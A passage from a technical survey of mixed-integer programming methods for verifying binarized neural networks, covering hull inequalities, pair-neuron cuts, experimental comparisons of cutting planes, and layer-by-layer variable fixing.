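The hull inequalities apply the same idea to every subset J of the inputs. For each piece, one works out the smallest or largest sum that the inputs in J can have there, and then weights these extremes by the z_i. Take J = {2, 3}. On the first two pieces, x₂ + x₃ can be 0. On the third piece the total is at least 1.5, so x₂ + x₃ is at least 0.5, and on the fourth it is at least 1.5. This gives

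x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.5z₃ + 1.5z₄,

which forces z₃ and z₄ to 0 at the input (1, 0, 0). The upper inequality for J = {1} is x₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄, and it forces z₁ to 0. Only z₂ remains, so the output must be ⅓. With two pieces and a rounded threshold, the same recipe gives the two families of inequalities for a binary neuron.

Separation takes more work with more pieces. For a binary neuron, one compares each p_j with u. A staircase with k flat pieces has k − 1 thresholds. For each threshold, one replaces u with the total weight that the LP solution puts on the pieces above it, and p_j is now the position of input j within its range. A separate pass over the n inputs for each threshold would take about nk steps.

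Anh-Nguyen and Huchette avoid this by sorting the inputs first. They then solve a series of simple knapsack problems, each starting from the previous solution, so the algorithm moves through the inputs and pieces only once. The total time is O(n log n + max(k, n)), where the n log n term comes from the sorting.

The method also covers other piecewise linear activations, because any such function is a sum of staircase functions that the algorithm can separate one at a time. A seven-piece approximation of the hyperbolic tangent needs only two staircase functions.

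Unlike Kim and Luedtke's program, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette's formulation allows the output on either side of a threshold when the weighted sum lies exactly on it. The big-M constraints without rounding do the same.

### Tests with 4 to 32 levels

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette trained four MNIST networks that differed only in their number of output levels. Each had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The first test used the LP bound alone, without branching, on 150 images and four values of ε from 0.008 to 0.032 under the ℓ∞ norm. The last column of the table gives the total gain over all four values.

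| Levels | Verified at ε = 0.032, big-M | Verified at ε = 0.032, with cuts | Extra verifications over all four ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 29 | 3 |
| 8 | 27 | 29 | 3 |
| 16 | 25 | 34 | 14 |
| 32 | 33 | 44 | 15 |

The cuts added little time in this test. At ε = 0.032, the time per image rose from 1.08 to 1.17 seconds with 4 levels, and from 1.14 to 1.41 seconds with 32. The extra time was worthwhile for the 32-level network, where the cuts verified a third more images in a quarter more time. With 4 levels, they verified only one more image out of 150, which hardly justifies a new algorithm. At ε = 0.008, the cuts made almost no difference for any of the networks, because the big-M bound already verified at least 138 of the images.

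The second test used exact search on ten images, with a limit of two minutes for ε = 0.008 and three minutes for ε = 0.016. Only the 4-level network at ε = 0.008 finished in time. The cuts reduced its average number of nodes from about 3,900 to 3,000, but the total time rose from 2.84 to 3.98 seconds. In the paper's figures, separation accounts for the entire increase, and the rest of the time is 2.84 seconds with or without cuts, with the same standard deviation. Identical times are odd for trees of such different sizes and may be a copying error.

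In the other five settings, the solver ran out of time both with and without cuts. The next table shows the gap that remained between the bound and the best solution found.

| Levels | ε | Gap with big-M | Gap with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008 | 5.89% | 4.19% |
| 16 | 0.008 | 4.46% | 4.28% |
| 4 | 0.016 | 13.09% | 11.57% |
| 8 | 0.016 | 12.48% | 12.33% |
| 16 | 0.016 | 11.41% | 9.34% |

The gap was smaller with cuts every time, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between images, and with ten images per setting they are weak evidence. In the only setting with a measured solution time, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette's formulation took 40% longer than big-M, so their tables don't support their conclusion that it is faster in most instances of exact search.

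### Why small jumps help

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette don't explain why the benefit grows with the number of levels, but the size of the jumps is a plausible reason. In the earlier example of a binary neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, the cuts lose their entire effect when 49 inputs are 1 and the other 51 rise from 0 to 1/51. The hull then allows any output from about 0.02 to 1.

If the neuron instead has 32 levels, with thresholds at 34.5, 35.5 and so on up to 64.5, the big-M constraints allow outputs from 0.24 to 0.78 for the same inputs, while the hull allows only 0.49 to 0.53. The cuts still remove more than nine tenths of the slack.

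The difference comes from how far the output jumps at a threshold. The slightly fractional inputs are an average of inputs on both sides of the threshold, so the hull has to allow the average of their outputs. With outputs of 0 and 1, that average can be almost anything in between. If neighbouring levels differ by only 1/31, a small error in the inputs causes only a small error in the output, and the next layer's cuts are useful too. A ReLU neuron has no jumps, which may partly explain why the cuts did so well in Anderson's tests.

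By this argument, networks with two levels should benefit least. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette's theory covers such networks, but they did not test one, and their results show only a rough trend. They trained one network for each number of levels, so some of the differences may come from the particular networks. The gain also didn't grow steadily with the number of levels. Networks with 8 levels did no better than those with 4, and 32 levels did hardly better than 16. Still, the cuts gave only three extra verifications at 4 levels, so there is little reason to expect much at two.

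## The convex hull of a pair of neurons

All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so some combinations of their outputs can never occur, even if each output is possible separately. Single-neuron cuts do not account for these shared inputs. Lubczyk and Neto therefore studied the convex hull of two neurons in the same layer.

### Two neurons with opposite weights

Let two neurons with bias 0 share four binary inputs. Neuron a has four weights of +1 and neuron b has four weights of −1, so their affine sums are always each other's negatives. They can't both be below zero, and at least one neuron always outputs 1:

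u_a + u_b ≥ 1.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Number of patterns | u_a | u_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When all four inputs are ½, each single-neuron hull allows any output from ⅓ to 1, so u_a = u_b = ⅓ is feasible for the LP, with a sum of only ⅔.

Each value of ⅓ is achievable for its neuron alone. Neuron a reaches it with a total weight of ⅔ on the four patterns with a single 1 and ⅓ on the pattern with four 1s. Neuron b reaches it with ⅔ on the patterns with three 1s and ⅓ on the pattern with none. Both mixtures average to ½ in every input, but the two neurons receive the same inputs, so they must share one mixture. Under neuron a's mixture, neuron b outputs 1 exactly when neuron a outputs 0, which gives u_b = ⅔.

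The cut u_a + u_b ≥ 1 doesn't contain the inputs, so it works even when every input is ½, where single-neuron cuts add nothing. The improvement is larger for wider layers. With 100 inputs, the single-neuron hulls allow both outputs to fall to 1/51, so their sum can be as low as about 0.04.

The pair hull has other new inequalities too. Two of them are

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 3 + u_a − 2u_b,

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1 + 2u_a − u_b,

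and one can check both against the five rows of the table. They exclude, for example, u_a = 1 with u_b = ⅓ when all inputs are ½. If neuron b is off in two thirds of a mixture, those patterns contain at least three 1s. The rest must contain at least two, since neuron a is always on. The average is then at least 2⅔, but inputs of ½ add up to 2.

With all inputs at ½, the single-neuron hulls allow every pair (u_a, u_b) in the square [⅓, 1]². The pair hull allows only the triangle with corners (⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅓) and (1, 1), which covers three eighths of that square.

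### Inputs on which the weights agree or differ

Most pairs of neurons have neither opposite nor identical weights. According to Kim and Luedtke, Lubczyk and Neto handle this general case by taking the convex hull of all points (x, u_a, u_b), where x is a 0/1 pattern and u_a and u_b are the two neurons' outputs for it. With n inputs, the hull lies in n + 2 dimensions. Lubczyk and Neto assume that n is even and larger than 2, that no weight is zero and that both biases are 0. The last assumption is restrictive because most trained neurons have a nonzero bias.

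Under these assumptions, only two counts matter. As before, let p_j = 1 mean that input j pushes neuron a towards an output of 1. If the two neurons have the same weight on that input, it pushes neuron b the same way, and otherwise it pushes neuron b the opposite way. Let d be the number of inputs with different weights. Let s be the number of agreeing inputs with p_j = 1, and t the number of differing inputs with p_j = 1. Then

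neuron a outputs 1 when s + t ≥ n/2,

neuron b outputs 1 when s + (d − t) ≥ n/2.

For 100 inputs and d = 50, the 2¹⁰⁰ input patterns reduce to 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations of s and t.

If both neurons are off, adding their two conditions gives 2s + d ≤ n − 2, so fewer than half of the agreeing inputs have p_j = 1. If neuron a is on and neuron b is off, subtracting the conditions shows that t is more than half of d, the number of differing inputs.

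Each of these facts yields cuts. With n = 100 and d = 50, for example, both neurons can be off only if s ≤ 24, and exactly one can be on only if s ≤ 49. This gives

s ≤ 24 + 25(u_a + u_b),

where s is now the sum of the p_j over the agreeing inputs and may be fractional. When all inputs are ½, s is 25 and the cut requires u_a + u_b ≥ 0.04. The single-neuron hulls already require about 0.039, so this pair gains almost nothing.

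The next table repeats this calculation for other values of d, again with 100 inputs, all equal to ½. The single-neuron hulls allow a sum as low as 0.039 and a difference as high as 0.98 in every row.

| Inputs with different weights | Smallest u_a + u_b in the pair hull | Largest u_a − u_b in the pair hull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.96 |
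| 90 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 98 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 |

The pair hull is a large improvement at this point only if the two neurons are nearly copies or nearly opposites. Two neurons with random weights would differ on about half of their inputs, and only about one such pair in 13,000 would differ on at most 30 or at least 70. Training doesn't produce random weights, so a real layer may contain more near-copies than this. They are easy to find because d depends only on the weights, so comparing all pairs once is enough for every image.

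The effect on the bound can be just as small. In the earlier example with 100 neurons per layer, the LP solution kept all outputs at ½ until the last hidden layer and reached a score difference of about 98 out of 100. Suppose that every two neurons in a layer differ on exactly half of their inputs. The pair hulls still allow all outputs to be ½ in the earlier layers. In the last hidden layer, they require u_a − u_b ≤ 25/26 for each pair. The 25 neurons that should output 1 can still do so, but the outputs of the 25 that should output 0 must rise from 1/51 to 1/26, which lowers the score difference to about 96.

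The calculation covers only one LP solution, and pair cuts may do more at others. But it suggests that accounting for shared inputs is not enough to fix the relaxation of a wide layer when the inputs themselves are undetermined.

### Generating the constraints

Lubczyk and Neto give complete descriptions of polytopes related to the outputs of a neuron pair, and combine them with disjunctive programming to generate constraints. The single-neuron proof split the input patterns into two groups by output, but a pair of neurons needs four, one for each of the output pairs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

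To test whether an LP solution lies in the pair hull, we look for four points, one in the hull of each group, and four nonnegative weights that add up to 1, such that the weighted average of the points is the LP solution. The weights for (1, 1) and (1, 0) must add up to u_a, and those for (1, 1) and (0, 1) to u_b. After the same scaling as in the single-neuron proof, finding these points and weights is a linear program, with about 400 variables for 100 inputs. If this program has no solution, the LP solution lies outside the pair hull, and linear programming duality gives an inequality that separates it from the hull.

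With opposite weights, (0, 0) never occurs, and u_a and u_b determine the weights of the other three groups. For example, neuron b is off only in the second group, so that group has weight 1 − u_b. In general, one degree of freedom remains, because the same u_a and u_b can result from neurons that tend to be on together or from neurons that tend to be on separately.

The hull of each group is also harder to describe than before. For a single neuron, rounding the threshold was enough to give every corner whole-number coordinates. For two neurons it isn't. Suppose the neurons have four inputs, agree on the first and differ on the other three. Both are on when

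p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ ≥ 2 and p₁ + 3 − (p₂ + p₃ + p₄) ≥ 2.

The point (½, 1, ½, 0) satisfies both conditions with equality and is a corner of the region they describe. Adding the conditions gives p₁ ≥ ½, so p₁ must be 1 in any 0/1 pattern that satisfies them. The extra inequality p₁ ≥ 1 removes the fractional corner. Under Lubczyk and Neto's assumptions, one such extra inequality per group is always enough to remove all fractional corners. This inequality contains only the agreeing inputs when the two outputs are equal, and only the differing inputs when they are not.

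For small n, one can also list all input patterns and use a computer to find the facets. PORTA, a program that Lubczyk and Neto cite, converts a list of points into the inequalities of their convex hull. This is useful for discovering patterns among the facets, but the number of points doubles with each additional input.

Lubczyk and Neto also propose using only specific families of facet-defining inequalities. A solver can then search only those families for violated inequalities. An LP solution that violates none of them may still lie outside the pair hull, so the resulting bound can be weaker than the one from the full description.

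### The number of pairs

A layer of m neurons has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs and 300 form 44,850. In Kim and Luedtke's largest network, the 600 neurons after the first hidden layer form 69,700 pairs in which both neurons are in the same layer.

With the disjunctive method, one round of separation would require solving up to 69,700 linear programs. Checking a family of facets that needs only one pass over the inputs would take far less computation, about 29 million steps per round. That is 128 times as many steps as one pass for each single neuron, but still a small computation.

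The size of the main LP would then be the bigger problem. If every pair contributed one cut, a program that started with 2,200 big-M constraints would grow to more than 70,000 after one round. Adding only the most violated cuts, or searching only pairs with nearly equal or nearly opposite weights, would keep it smaller.

Some pair inequalities also have very few variables. The cut u_a + u_b ≥ 1 has two, whereas a single-neuron cut can contain every input of the neuron. This pair cut follows from the weights alone, so it holds for every input to the network, but the two-variable inequalities that Kim and Luedtke derive layer by layer can depend on the image and on ε.

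Larger groups of neurons would capture more of what the neurons share, but a layer of 100 already has 161,700 groups of three. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that, for ReLU networks, relaxing several neurons together remains incomplete in general, even if the method can describe any finite number of neurons and layers optimally. Splitting the input region into convex pieces or adding specially designed neurons to the network can restore completeness. The result doesn't carry over directly to BNNs, whose allowed inputs form a finite set.

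### The experiments with pair cuts

Lubczyk and Neto describe their experiments as preliminary. They compared the alternative with the inequalities from *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks*, but used only selected facet families, so the experiments don't measure what the complete pair hull could achieve.

According to Kim and Luedtke, the tests solved a relaxation of the integer program for one fixed wrong class, so a successful test ruled out only that class.

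Kim and Luedtke report that the pair inequalities improved the LP bound somewhat over the single-neuron ones, "but this does translate to significant improvement" in the ability to solve the verification problem. The "but" makes sense only if a "not" is missing, so they almost certainly mean that the better bound did not help much with verification. Lubczyk and Neto don't mention a gain in speed or in the number of verified images in their abstract either.

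## Whether single-neuron cuts shorten the search

Lubczyk and Neto's pair cuts improved the LP bound but did little to help verification. Kim and Luedtke tested the single-neuron cuts directly and found that they slowed verification. The cuts barely changed the bound on Kim and Luedtke's own networks. On the smaller networks from 2021, they lowered the bound by as much as four fifths, but verification still took longer.

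### With and without cuts on nine networks

The test reuses the single program, the nine MNIST networks and the search for hard values of ε from the comparison with the per-class programs. Before branching, Kim and Luedtke run their cutting loop on the second and later hidden layers until the LP solution violates no inequality or the bound has stalled for ten rounds. The cuts then stay in the program as ordinary constraints, and Gurobi has the rest of the hour for branch and bound.

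As before, the LP gap is the LP bound minus the value of the best solution found, divided by the largest score difference the last hidden layer could produce. The more usual divisor, the value of the best solution, can be close to zero, and a few such instances would dominate the average.

The table gives the results under the ℓ₁ norm, with time-outs in brackets. The times are again shifted geometric means.

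| Network | Shared instances | Time without cuts (s) | Time with cuts (s) | LP gap without cuts | LP gap with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 29.4 (0) | 31.6 (0) | 116.4% | 116.4% |
| 2 | 60 | 119.6 (0) | 124.3 (0) | 120.8% | 120.8% |
| 3 | 52 | 779.5 (10) | 842.5 (13) | 131.2% | 132.9% |
| 4 | 59 | 58.4 (2) | 75.4 (1) | 125.4% | 124.9% |
| 5 | 55 | 296.1 (9) | 377.9 (9) | 137.4% | 137.8% |
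| 6 | 46 | 612.2 (13) | 942.1 (14) | 150.7% | 153.3% |
| 7 | 52 | 267.8 (12) | 376.7 (15) | 144.1% | 150.2% |
| 8 | 36 | 582.5 (12) | 722.1 (12) | 178.8% | 179.3% |
| 9 | 25 | 1,183.8 (11) | 1,445.2 (11) | 180.2% | 180.2% |

With the cuts, the mean time over all 445 instances rose from 211.7 to 258.9 seconds, and the number solved within the hour fell from 376 to 370. The mean number of nodes rose from about 9,200 to 9,500. The difference of six instances could be chance, but the mean time rose on every network, by 4% to 8% on the three with two hidden layers and by 22% to 54% on the deeper ones. The mean largest ε verified didn't increase on any network and fell on four, with the largest drop on network 6, from 4.30 to 3.95.

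The LP gap was larger with cuts on five networks, although adding a constraint can't raise an LP bound. On those networks the solver must have found worse solutions in the runs with cuts, which widens the gap and hides any small improvement in the bound. On networks 1, 2 and 9 the gaps with and without cuts are the same to the last printed digit, so the cuts probably did not change the bound there.

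The LP bound has to fall to zero for an image to be verified at the first node. In the earlier example with 100 neurons per layer, the bound started at about 98% of the largest possible score difference. If it starts near that level here, the cuts would have to reduce the gap by almost 100 percentage points, but the largest reduction in the table is half a percentage point.

The cuts also performed poorly without early stopping. Kim and Luedtke ran the solver until it had found the exact maximum or run out of time, so that every improvement in the bound could count. Adding the cuts raised the mean time from 298.2 to 352.0 seconds and the average gap between the final bound and the best solution from 22.5% to 24.4%. The solver finished 347 instances both with and without the cuts.

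It is less clear where the extra time went. Generating the cuts could account for much of the 47-second rise if the reported times include it, as the shared one-hour limit suggests. Generation took only 10.8 seconds on average, but adding a few seconds to a fast run can raise a geometric mean sharply. For example, two runs of 10 and 3,000 seconds have a shifted geometric mean of 181 seconds, and adding 11 seconds to each raises it to 256. Cut generation is a less convincing explanation for the additional time-outs, which suggest that the search itself also slowed down.

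### The other two norms

On network 5, the cuts did more harm under the ℓ∞ norm than under ℓ₁. Over 49 instances, the mean time rose from 98.6 to 147.2 seconds with the cuts, and the number solved fell from 38 to 35. The node count hardly changed, going from 1,298 to 1,284. When the solver had to find the exact maximum, the node count rose from 2,183 to 2,588, and the average remaining gap rose from 31.8% to 46.8%. The largest ε verified fell on average from 0.026 to 0.020, or from about 6.6 to 5.1 grey levels per pixel.

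Under ℓ₂ the cuts made little difference. The solver finished 12 of 22 instances with or without them, the LP gap stayed at 165.1%, and the largest verified ε stayed at 0.051. The mean time rose from 1,215.6 to 1,305.9 seconds, and generating the cuts took 35.1 seconds.

### The 2021 networks again

These results disagreed with those from 2021, when the same inequalities had clearly lowered the LP bound. Kim and Luedtke suggested that the difference came from the first hidden layer, which had cuts only in the 2021 experiments, which used black-and-white images. To test this explanation and check their implementation, they obtained the six trained networks from the 2021 experiments and ran the comparison on those.

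The comparison uses one image of each digit, with ε from 1 to 5 under the ℓ₁ norm, so that between one and five pixels could flip. It uses the per-class programs because the 2021 experiments had fixed the wrong class in advance. The LP bound in the table is an average over all ten images and nine wrong classes. The time covers all nine programs for an image, and the number in brackets is the number of images for which at least one program timed out.

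| Neurons in each hidden layer | ε | LP bound without cuts | LP bound with cuts | Time without cuts (s) | Time with cuts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 24.5 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 5 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| 64 | 1 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 64 | 5 | 50.8 | 22.9 | 4.1 | 17.2 |
| 128 | 1 | 80.7 | 15.9 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 128 | 5 | 81.6 | 31.8 | 9.3 | 49.3 |
| 32, 32 | 1 | 22.1 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
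| 32, 32 | 5 | 22.1 | 18.1 | 1.5 | 25.6 |
| 64, 64 | 1 | 29.9 | 12.7 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| 64, 64 | 5 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 7.5 | 84.8 |
| 128, 128 | 1 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 5.3 | 16.3 |
| 128, 128 | 2 | 45.0 | 36.2 | 28.7 | 1,347.6 (3) |
| 128, 128 | 5 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 64.9 | 1,175.9 (4) |

In all 30 combinations of network and ε in the full experiment, the cuts lowered the mean bound but lengthened the mean time. With two layers of 32 neurons and ε = 1, they lowered the bound by 80%, and verification took four times as long. With two layers of 128 neurons and ε = 2, they lowered the bound by a fifth, and verification took 47 times as long.

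The lower bounds support the guess about the first layer, but the experiment doesn't isolate that layer's effect. The 2021 networks are also smaller and shallower than the others, and the programs treat one class at a time. Running the same networks with cuts only in the second hidden layer would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the first layer.

In the re-test, the better relaxation did not help an exact search. This doesn't refute the 2021 paper either. According to its abstract, *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks* improves verification "via convex optimization", which means solving the relaxation and checking whether its bound is zero or less, with no branching. A mean bound of 4.5 instead of 22.1 could well let that method verify more images, but Kim and Luedtke report only the means, so how many individual bounds reached zero is unknown.

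### Why a much lower bound saved no time

Without cuts, the LP bound barely changes with ε. For the networks with two hidden layers, it is the same at ε = 1 and ε = 5 to every printed digit. Yet the solver took only about a second to solve all nine programs on the smallest networks, so it must have closed a very large gap with very little search. The problems are easier than their LP bounds suggest. When a single black-and-white pixel may flip, there are only 785 allowed images, and running the network on each would verify the input. With up to two flips there are about 308,000 images, and with up to five there are about 2.4 trillion, so enumeration becomes unattractive only at larger values of ε.

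A likely reason for the quick search is that most first-layer neurons can't change their output. If a first-layer neuron outputs 0 for the original image and is d pixel flips short of outputting 1, with d larger than ε, then its output u is 0 for every allowed image. The big-M constraints still let u take a large fractional value in the LP, which inflates the bound. But when the solver branches on u, the u = 1 branch is infeasible, because even fractional pixel changes can't add up to d. The solver discards that branch and continues in the other, so a hundred such neurons add a long chain of nodes with one dead end at each, and the tree doesn't grow exponentially.

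The cuts limit the same neuron to u ≤ ε/d, which explains why the bound falls so far in the networks with one hidden layer. But u may still be fractional, so the solver may still have to branch on the neuron to establish that its output is 0. In that case, the cuts have brought u closer to 0 in the LP, but one branching step would have set it to 0 without them.

Cuts can help more with neurons that can actually flip. For a neuron with d = 3 and ε = 5, they make the LP use three of the five pixel changes to set u to 1. This could reduce branching noticeably, but such neurons also give the second layer fractional inputs, for which its own cuts are weak. That would fit the results for two layers of 128 neurons, where the bound fell by 41% at ε = 1 but by less than 4% at ε = 5.

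There was also very little time to save. On the network with 32 neurons, the solver took about 0.13 seconds per program at ε = 1. The stopping rule requires at least ten rounds of cut generation, each with its own LP, unless no violated inequalities are left. Even if the cuts had removed the entire search, all their rounds would have had to finish within 0.13 seconds to avoid adding time.

This can't explain the runs that went from half a minute to more than twenty minutes. Kim and Luedtke report neither node counts nor cut-generation times for the re-test, so the explanation here is an estimate. The network with two layers of 128 neurons has 512 big-M constraints, with about 230,000 coefficients in total. One round can add up to 512 cuts. A first-layer cut contains perhaps half of the 784 pixels, so ten full rounds would bring the number of coefficients to well over a million. An LP that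 large takes much longer to solve, both during cut generation and at every node of the tree. On the networks with grey images, each cut contains at most a few hundred hidden neurons and no pixels, which may be why the slowdown there was milder.

### When a set of cuts pays for itself

Even when cuts do improve the bound, the gain in nodes comes in steps. Kazachkov, Le Bodic and Sankaranarayanan (2021), in *An Abstract Model for Branch and Cut*, describe a search by a few numbers. In the simplest case, the solver has to improve the bound by Z in total, branching improves it by r in both branches, and a round of cuts improves it by c. After k rounds of cuts, the branching part of the tree has depth δ = (Z − ck)/r, rounded up, and the whole tree has

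k + 2^(δ+1) − 1

nodes, counting each round of cuts as one.

In their example, Z = 6, r = 3 and c = 1. Branching alone needs seven nodes. One round of cuts raises the total to eight and a second round raises it to nine, because the remaining distance still requires two layers of branching. A third round removes a layer, and the total drops to six. Cuts therefore save nodes only if together they remove at least one complete layer of the tree.

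Slower nodes can cancel even that gain. Suppose the original LP takes one unit of time to solve, and each round of cuts adds 20% of that time to every later LP. The three rounds then take 1, 1.2 and 1.4 units, and each of the three remaining nodes takes 1.6. The smaller tree takes 8.4 units in total, compared with 7 for the larger one.

In this model, cuts always shorten the search on a sufficiently hard instance, because each round improves the bound by the same amount while the number of nodes doubles with every layer of the tree. Cuts for BNNs don't give the same improvement each round. At ε = 5, all the rounds together lowered the mean bound by 1.7 on the network with two layers of 128 neurons, and the stopping rule ends the rounds when more of them would barely improve the bound. An improvement of 1.7 can remove the last layer of the tree only at nodes where the bound was already within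 1.7 of zero.

A tighter relaxation can also make the tree larger. The solver chooses each branching variable from the current LP solution. A cut changes that solution and so can lead to a different tree. Any tree that proves a bound for the looser program also proves it for the tighter one, but the solver doesn't reuse the old tree. Shah, Dey and Molinaro (2024) prove in *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations* that every rule that branches only on fractional variables sometimes builds a larger tree for a tighter relaxation.

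They also construct a family of problems in which adding a single cut can make the search tree far larger. Each problem consists of n copies of a small program with two integer variables, x and y. The solver uses full strong branching, so it tries a branch on every fractional variable and picks the one that improves the bound most. Without the cut, it branches on y first. One of the two branches then settles that copy at once, the other ends after one more step, and the whole tree has at most 4n + 1 nodes. The cut improves the bound, but it also makes x look like the better choice. Branching on x leaves y undecided in both branches, and the tree grows to at least 6(2^⌊n/9⌋ − 1) nodes. For 180 copies, that is more than six million nodes instead of at most 721.

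This is a worst case, so Shah and colleagues also measured how often trees grow in practice. On 100 random knapsack problems, about a fifth of the individual cuts made the tree larger. When they added all the cuts for a problem at once, the tree grew in eight problems, and in all eight the cuts had closed at most 10% of the distance between the LP bound and the integer optimum. They then ran 21 standard benchmark problems with up to ten rounds of the cuts that the solver SCIP generates by default. The tree never grew when the cuts closed more than 20% of the distance. Below that level, its size was hard to predict, and for one problem it increased more than twentyfold in a single round.

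On the networks with grey images, the single-neuron cuts fall far below the 20% mark. They reduced the LP gap only on network 4, by about 0.4%. The size of the search tree seems to change almost at random. Node counts rose by 3% for verification under ℓ₁, stayed about the same under ℓ₂, and rose by 19% for exact optimisation under ℓ∞. The 20% mark is only a rough guide, because Gurobi's branching rule differs from the one in these experiments, but a 0.4% reduction gives little reason to expect a smaller tree.

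For the smallest of the 2021 networks, the guide suggests the opposite. With 32 hidden neurons and no output biases, a score difference can't be lower than −64, so the drop from 24.5 to 6.2 closed at least a fifth of the distance to the optimum. The search tree may well have shrunk, but by too few nodes to make up for the time spent on the cuts.

### Variants that the test leaves open

Kim and Luedtke tested one way of using the inequalities, a not especially favourable one in which all cuts stay in the program for the whole search. When the rounds stop because the bound has stalled, the last ten have improved it by less than 1% in total, so most of their cuts probably do little. On the largest network, those ten rounds could add as many as 12,000 constraints. Solvers routinely discard their own cuts once these become slack, meaning that the LP solution satisfies them as strict inequalities.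 Doing the same here would remove much of the extra work at each node but wouldn't improve the bound.

Looking for cuts inside the search tree would be more promising, because the cuts become stronger as branching fixes a neuron's inputs. The solver could do this through the kind of callback that Anderson and colleagues used for ReLU networks. Each cut follows from the weights alone, so a cut found in one branch is valid in all the others and the solver could reuse it. The solver would still have to find such cuts before branching made them unnecessary.

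Theory doesn't settle whether this would work. Han and Kazachkov (2026), in *The Strength of Root Cuts in an Extended Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model*, add the time for generating cuts to the earlier model. (This is Boyang Han, not the Shaoning Han of the single-neuron hull.) They prove that if both branches always improve the bound equally, some fastest tree has all its cuts before the first branching. If the branches are unequal, adding cuts deeper in the tree can be faster. In one example, a tree with one round of cuts at the start has 10 nodes and takes 12.7 units of time, while a tree that adds cuts only in some branches has 11 nodes and takes 12.2. They also show that the best tree with cuts only at the start is never arbitrarily slower than the fastest tree.

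The first theorem doesn't apply to BNNs because branching can be very unequal, as with the first-layer neurons for which one branch is infeasible. The result about cuts at the start doesn't apply either, because in the model a cut's strength depends only on how many cuts of its kind came before it. *Sharp Logarithmic Thresholds for Cut Schedules in an Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model* (2026) makes a similar assumption. In a BNN, the strength of a single-neuron cut depends on how close the neuron's inputs are to 0 and 1, and branching changes those values.

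Work on verifying ordinary networks offers some encouragement. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) derive cuts from the branch-and-bound search, and these cuts increased the number of instances their verifier could settle. However, the cuts are not hull inequalities for single neurons, and the networks are not binarised.

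Kim and Luedtke also did not test the cuts in the first hidden layer, because they did not try the version that works for grey pixels. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so for small ε this version should limit first-layer outputs almost as well as the cuts did for black-and-white images. Using it would probably lower the LP bound on the nine larger networks, but it would also add many cuts that contain hundreds of pixels each. On the 2021 networks, such cuts came with longer solution times at every ε.

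## Inequalities derived layer by layer

Single-neuron cuts follow from a neuron's weights and bias, so they hold for every image and every ε. But they can't rule out an output just because no allowed image produces it. When only a few pixels may change, the outputs of many hidden neurons can't change, and the program could use that information. Kim and Luedtke therefore derive inequalities from the allowed images instead, working forwards from the first hidden layer. On the nine networks where single-neuron cuts lengthened the search, these inequalities made the search about eight times as fast on average.

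### Carrying the allowed region forward

Let X_0 be the set of allowed inputs, and let X_ℓ be the set of output patterns that hidden layer ℓ can produce from them. The score difference depends only on the last hidden layer, so with a full description of that layer's set, we could ignore the earlier layers. But finding such a description is as hard as the verification problem. Kim and Luedtke instead use an outer approximation for each layer, which is a set that contains every pattern in X_ℓ and usually some that no allowed input produces.

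The method processes the hidden layers in order. For each layer, it treats every pattern in the previous layer's outer approximation as a possible input and searches for simple constraints that the layer's outputs always satisfy. These constraints define the next outer approximation. They are valid for the real network because the patterns considered include all the real ones. The method can miss a constraint that holds for all the real patterns but fails for one of the extra ones.

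### Variable fixing

The simplest constraint sets a neuron's output to a constant. In the standard encoding, a neuron outputs 1 when its sum S is above the threshold R and 0 when S is below it, and S never equals R. Theorem 4 in Kim and Luedtke's paper uses bounds on S over the outer approximation of the previous layer. The output is always 0 if the largest value of S over that set is at most R, and always 1 if the smallest value is at least R. In both cases, the solver can replace the output variable with a constant and drop the neuron's two big-M constraints.

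In the first hidden layer, a short formula gives these extremes. A pixel x_j enters the affine sum as 2x_j − 1, so changing it by δ moves the sum by at most 2δ. Under the ℓ₁ norm, all the changes together move the sum by at most 2ε. If ε = 5 and a neuron's sum is 11 for the original image, the sum can fall by at most 10, to 1, so the neuron always outputs 1. If the sum were 9, it could fall to −1, and the neuron would have to stay in the program as a variable. The exact limit can be slightly lower than 2ε, because pixels move in whole grey levels and some are already black or white.

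For ℓ∞, every pixel changes by ε in the direction that helps, or until it reaches black or white. For ℓ₂, the best change is spread evenly, since large changes to single pixels use up the limit quickly. All useful pixels change by the same number of grey levels, the largest the limit permits, and then as many of them as possible change by one more level.

In the later layers, as long as the outer approximation consists only of fixings, counting is enough to test whether a neuron's output is constant. For example, a neuron with 100 inputs, no zero weights and zero bias outputs 1 when at least 50 inputs push it towards 1. If 70 of its inputs are constant and 52 of those push towards 1, the output is always 1. If only 15 of the 70 do, the 30 free inputs can raise the count to at most 45, so the output is always 0. If 40 do, the count can be anywhere from 40 to 70, so the neuron remains free.

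When ε = 0, every first-layer neuron is constant, so every neuron in the later layers is too. Fixing the neurons then amounts to running the network once, while the big-M relaxation can still be very loose.

The first-layer cuts on the 2021 networks could leave a constant neuron's output fractional, and they added long constraints. Fixing the neuron sets its output to the true value and makes the program smaller.

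### Bound tightening in ReLU networks

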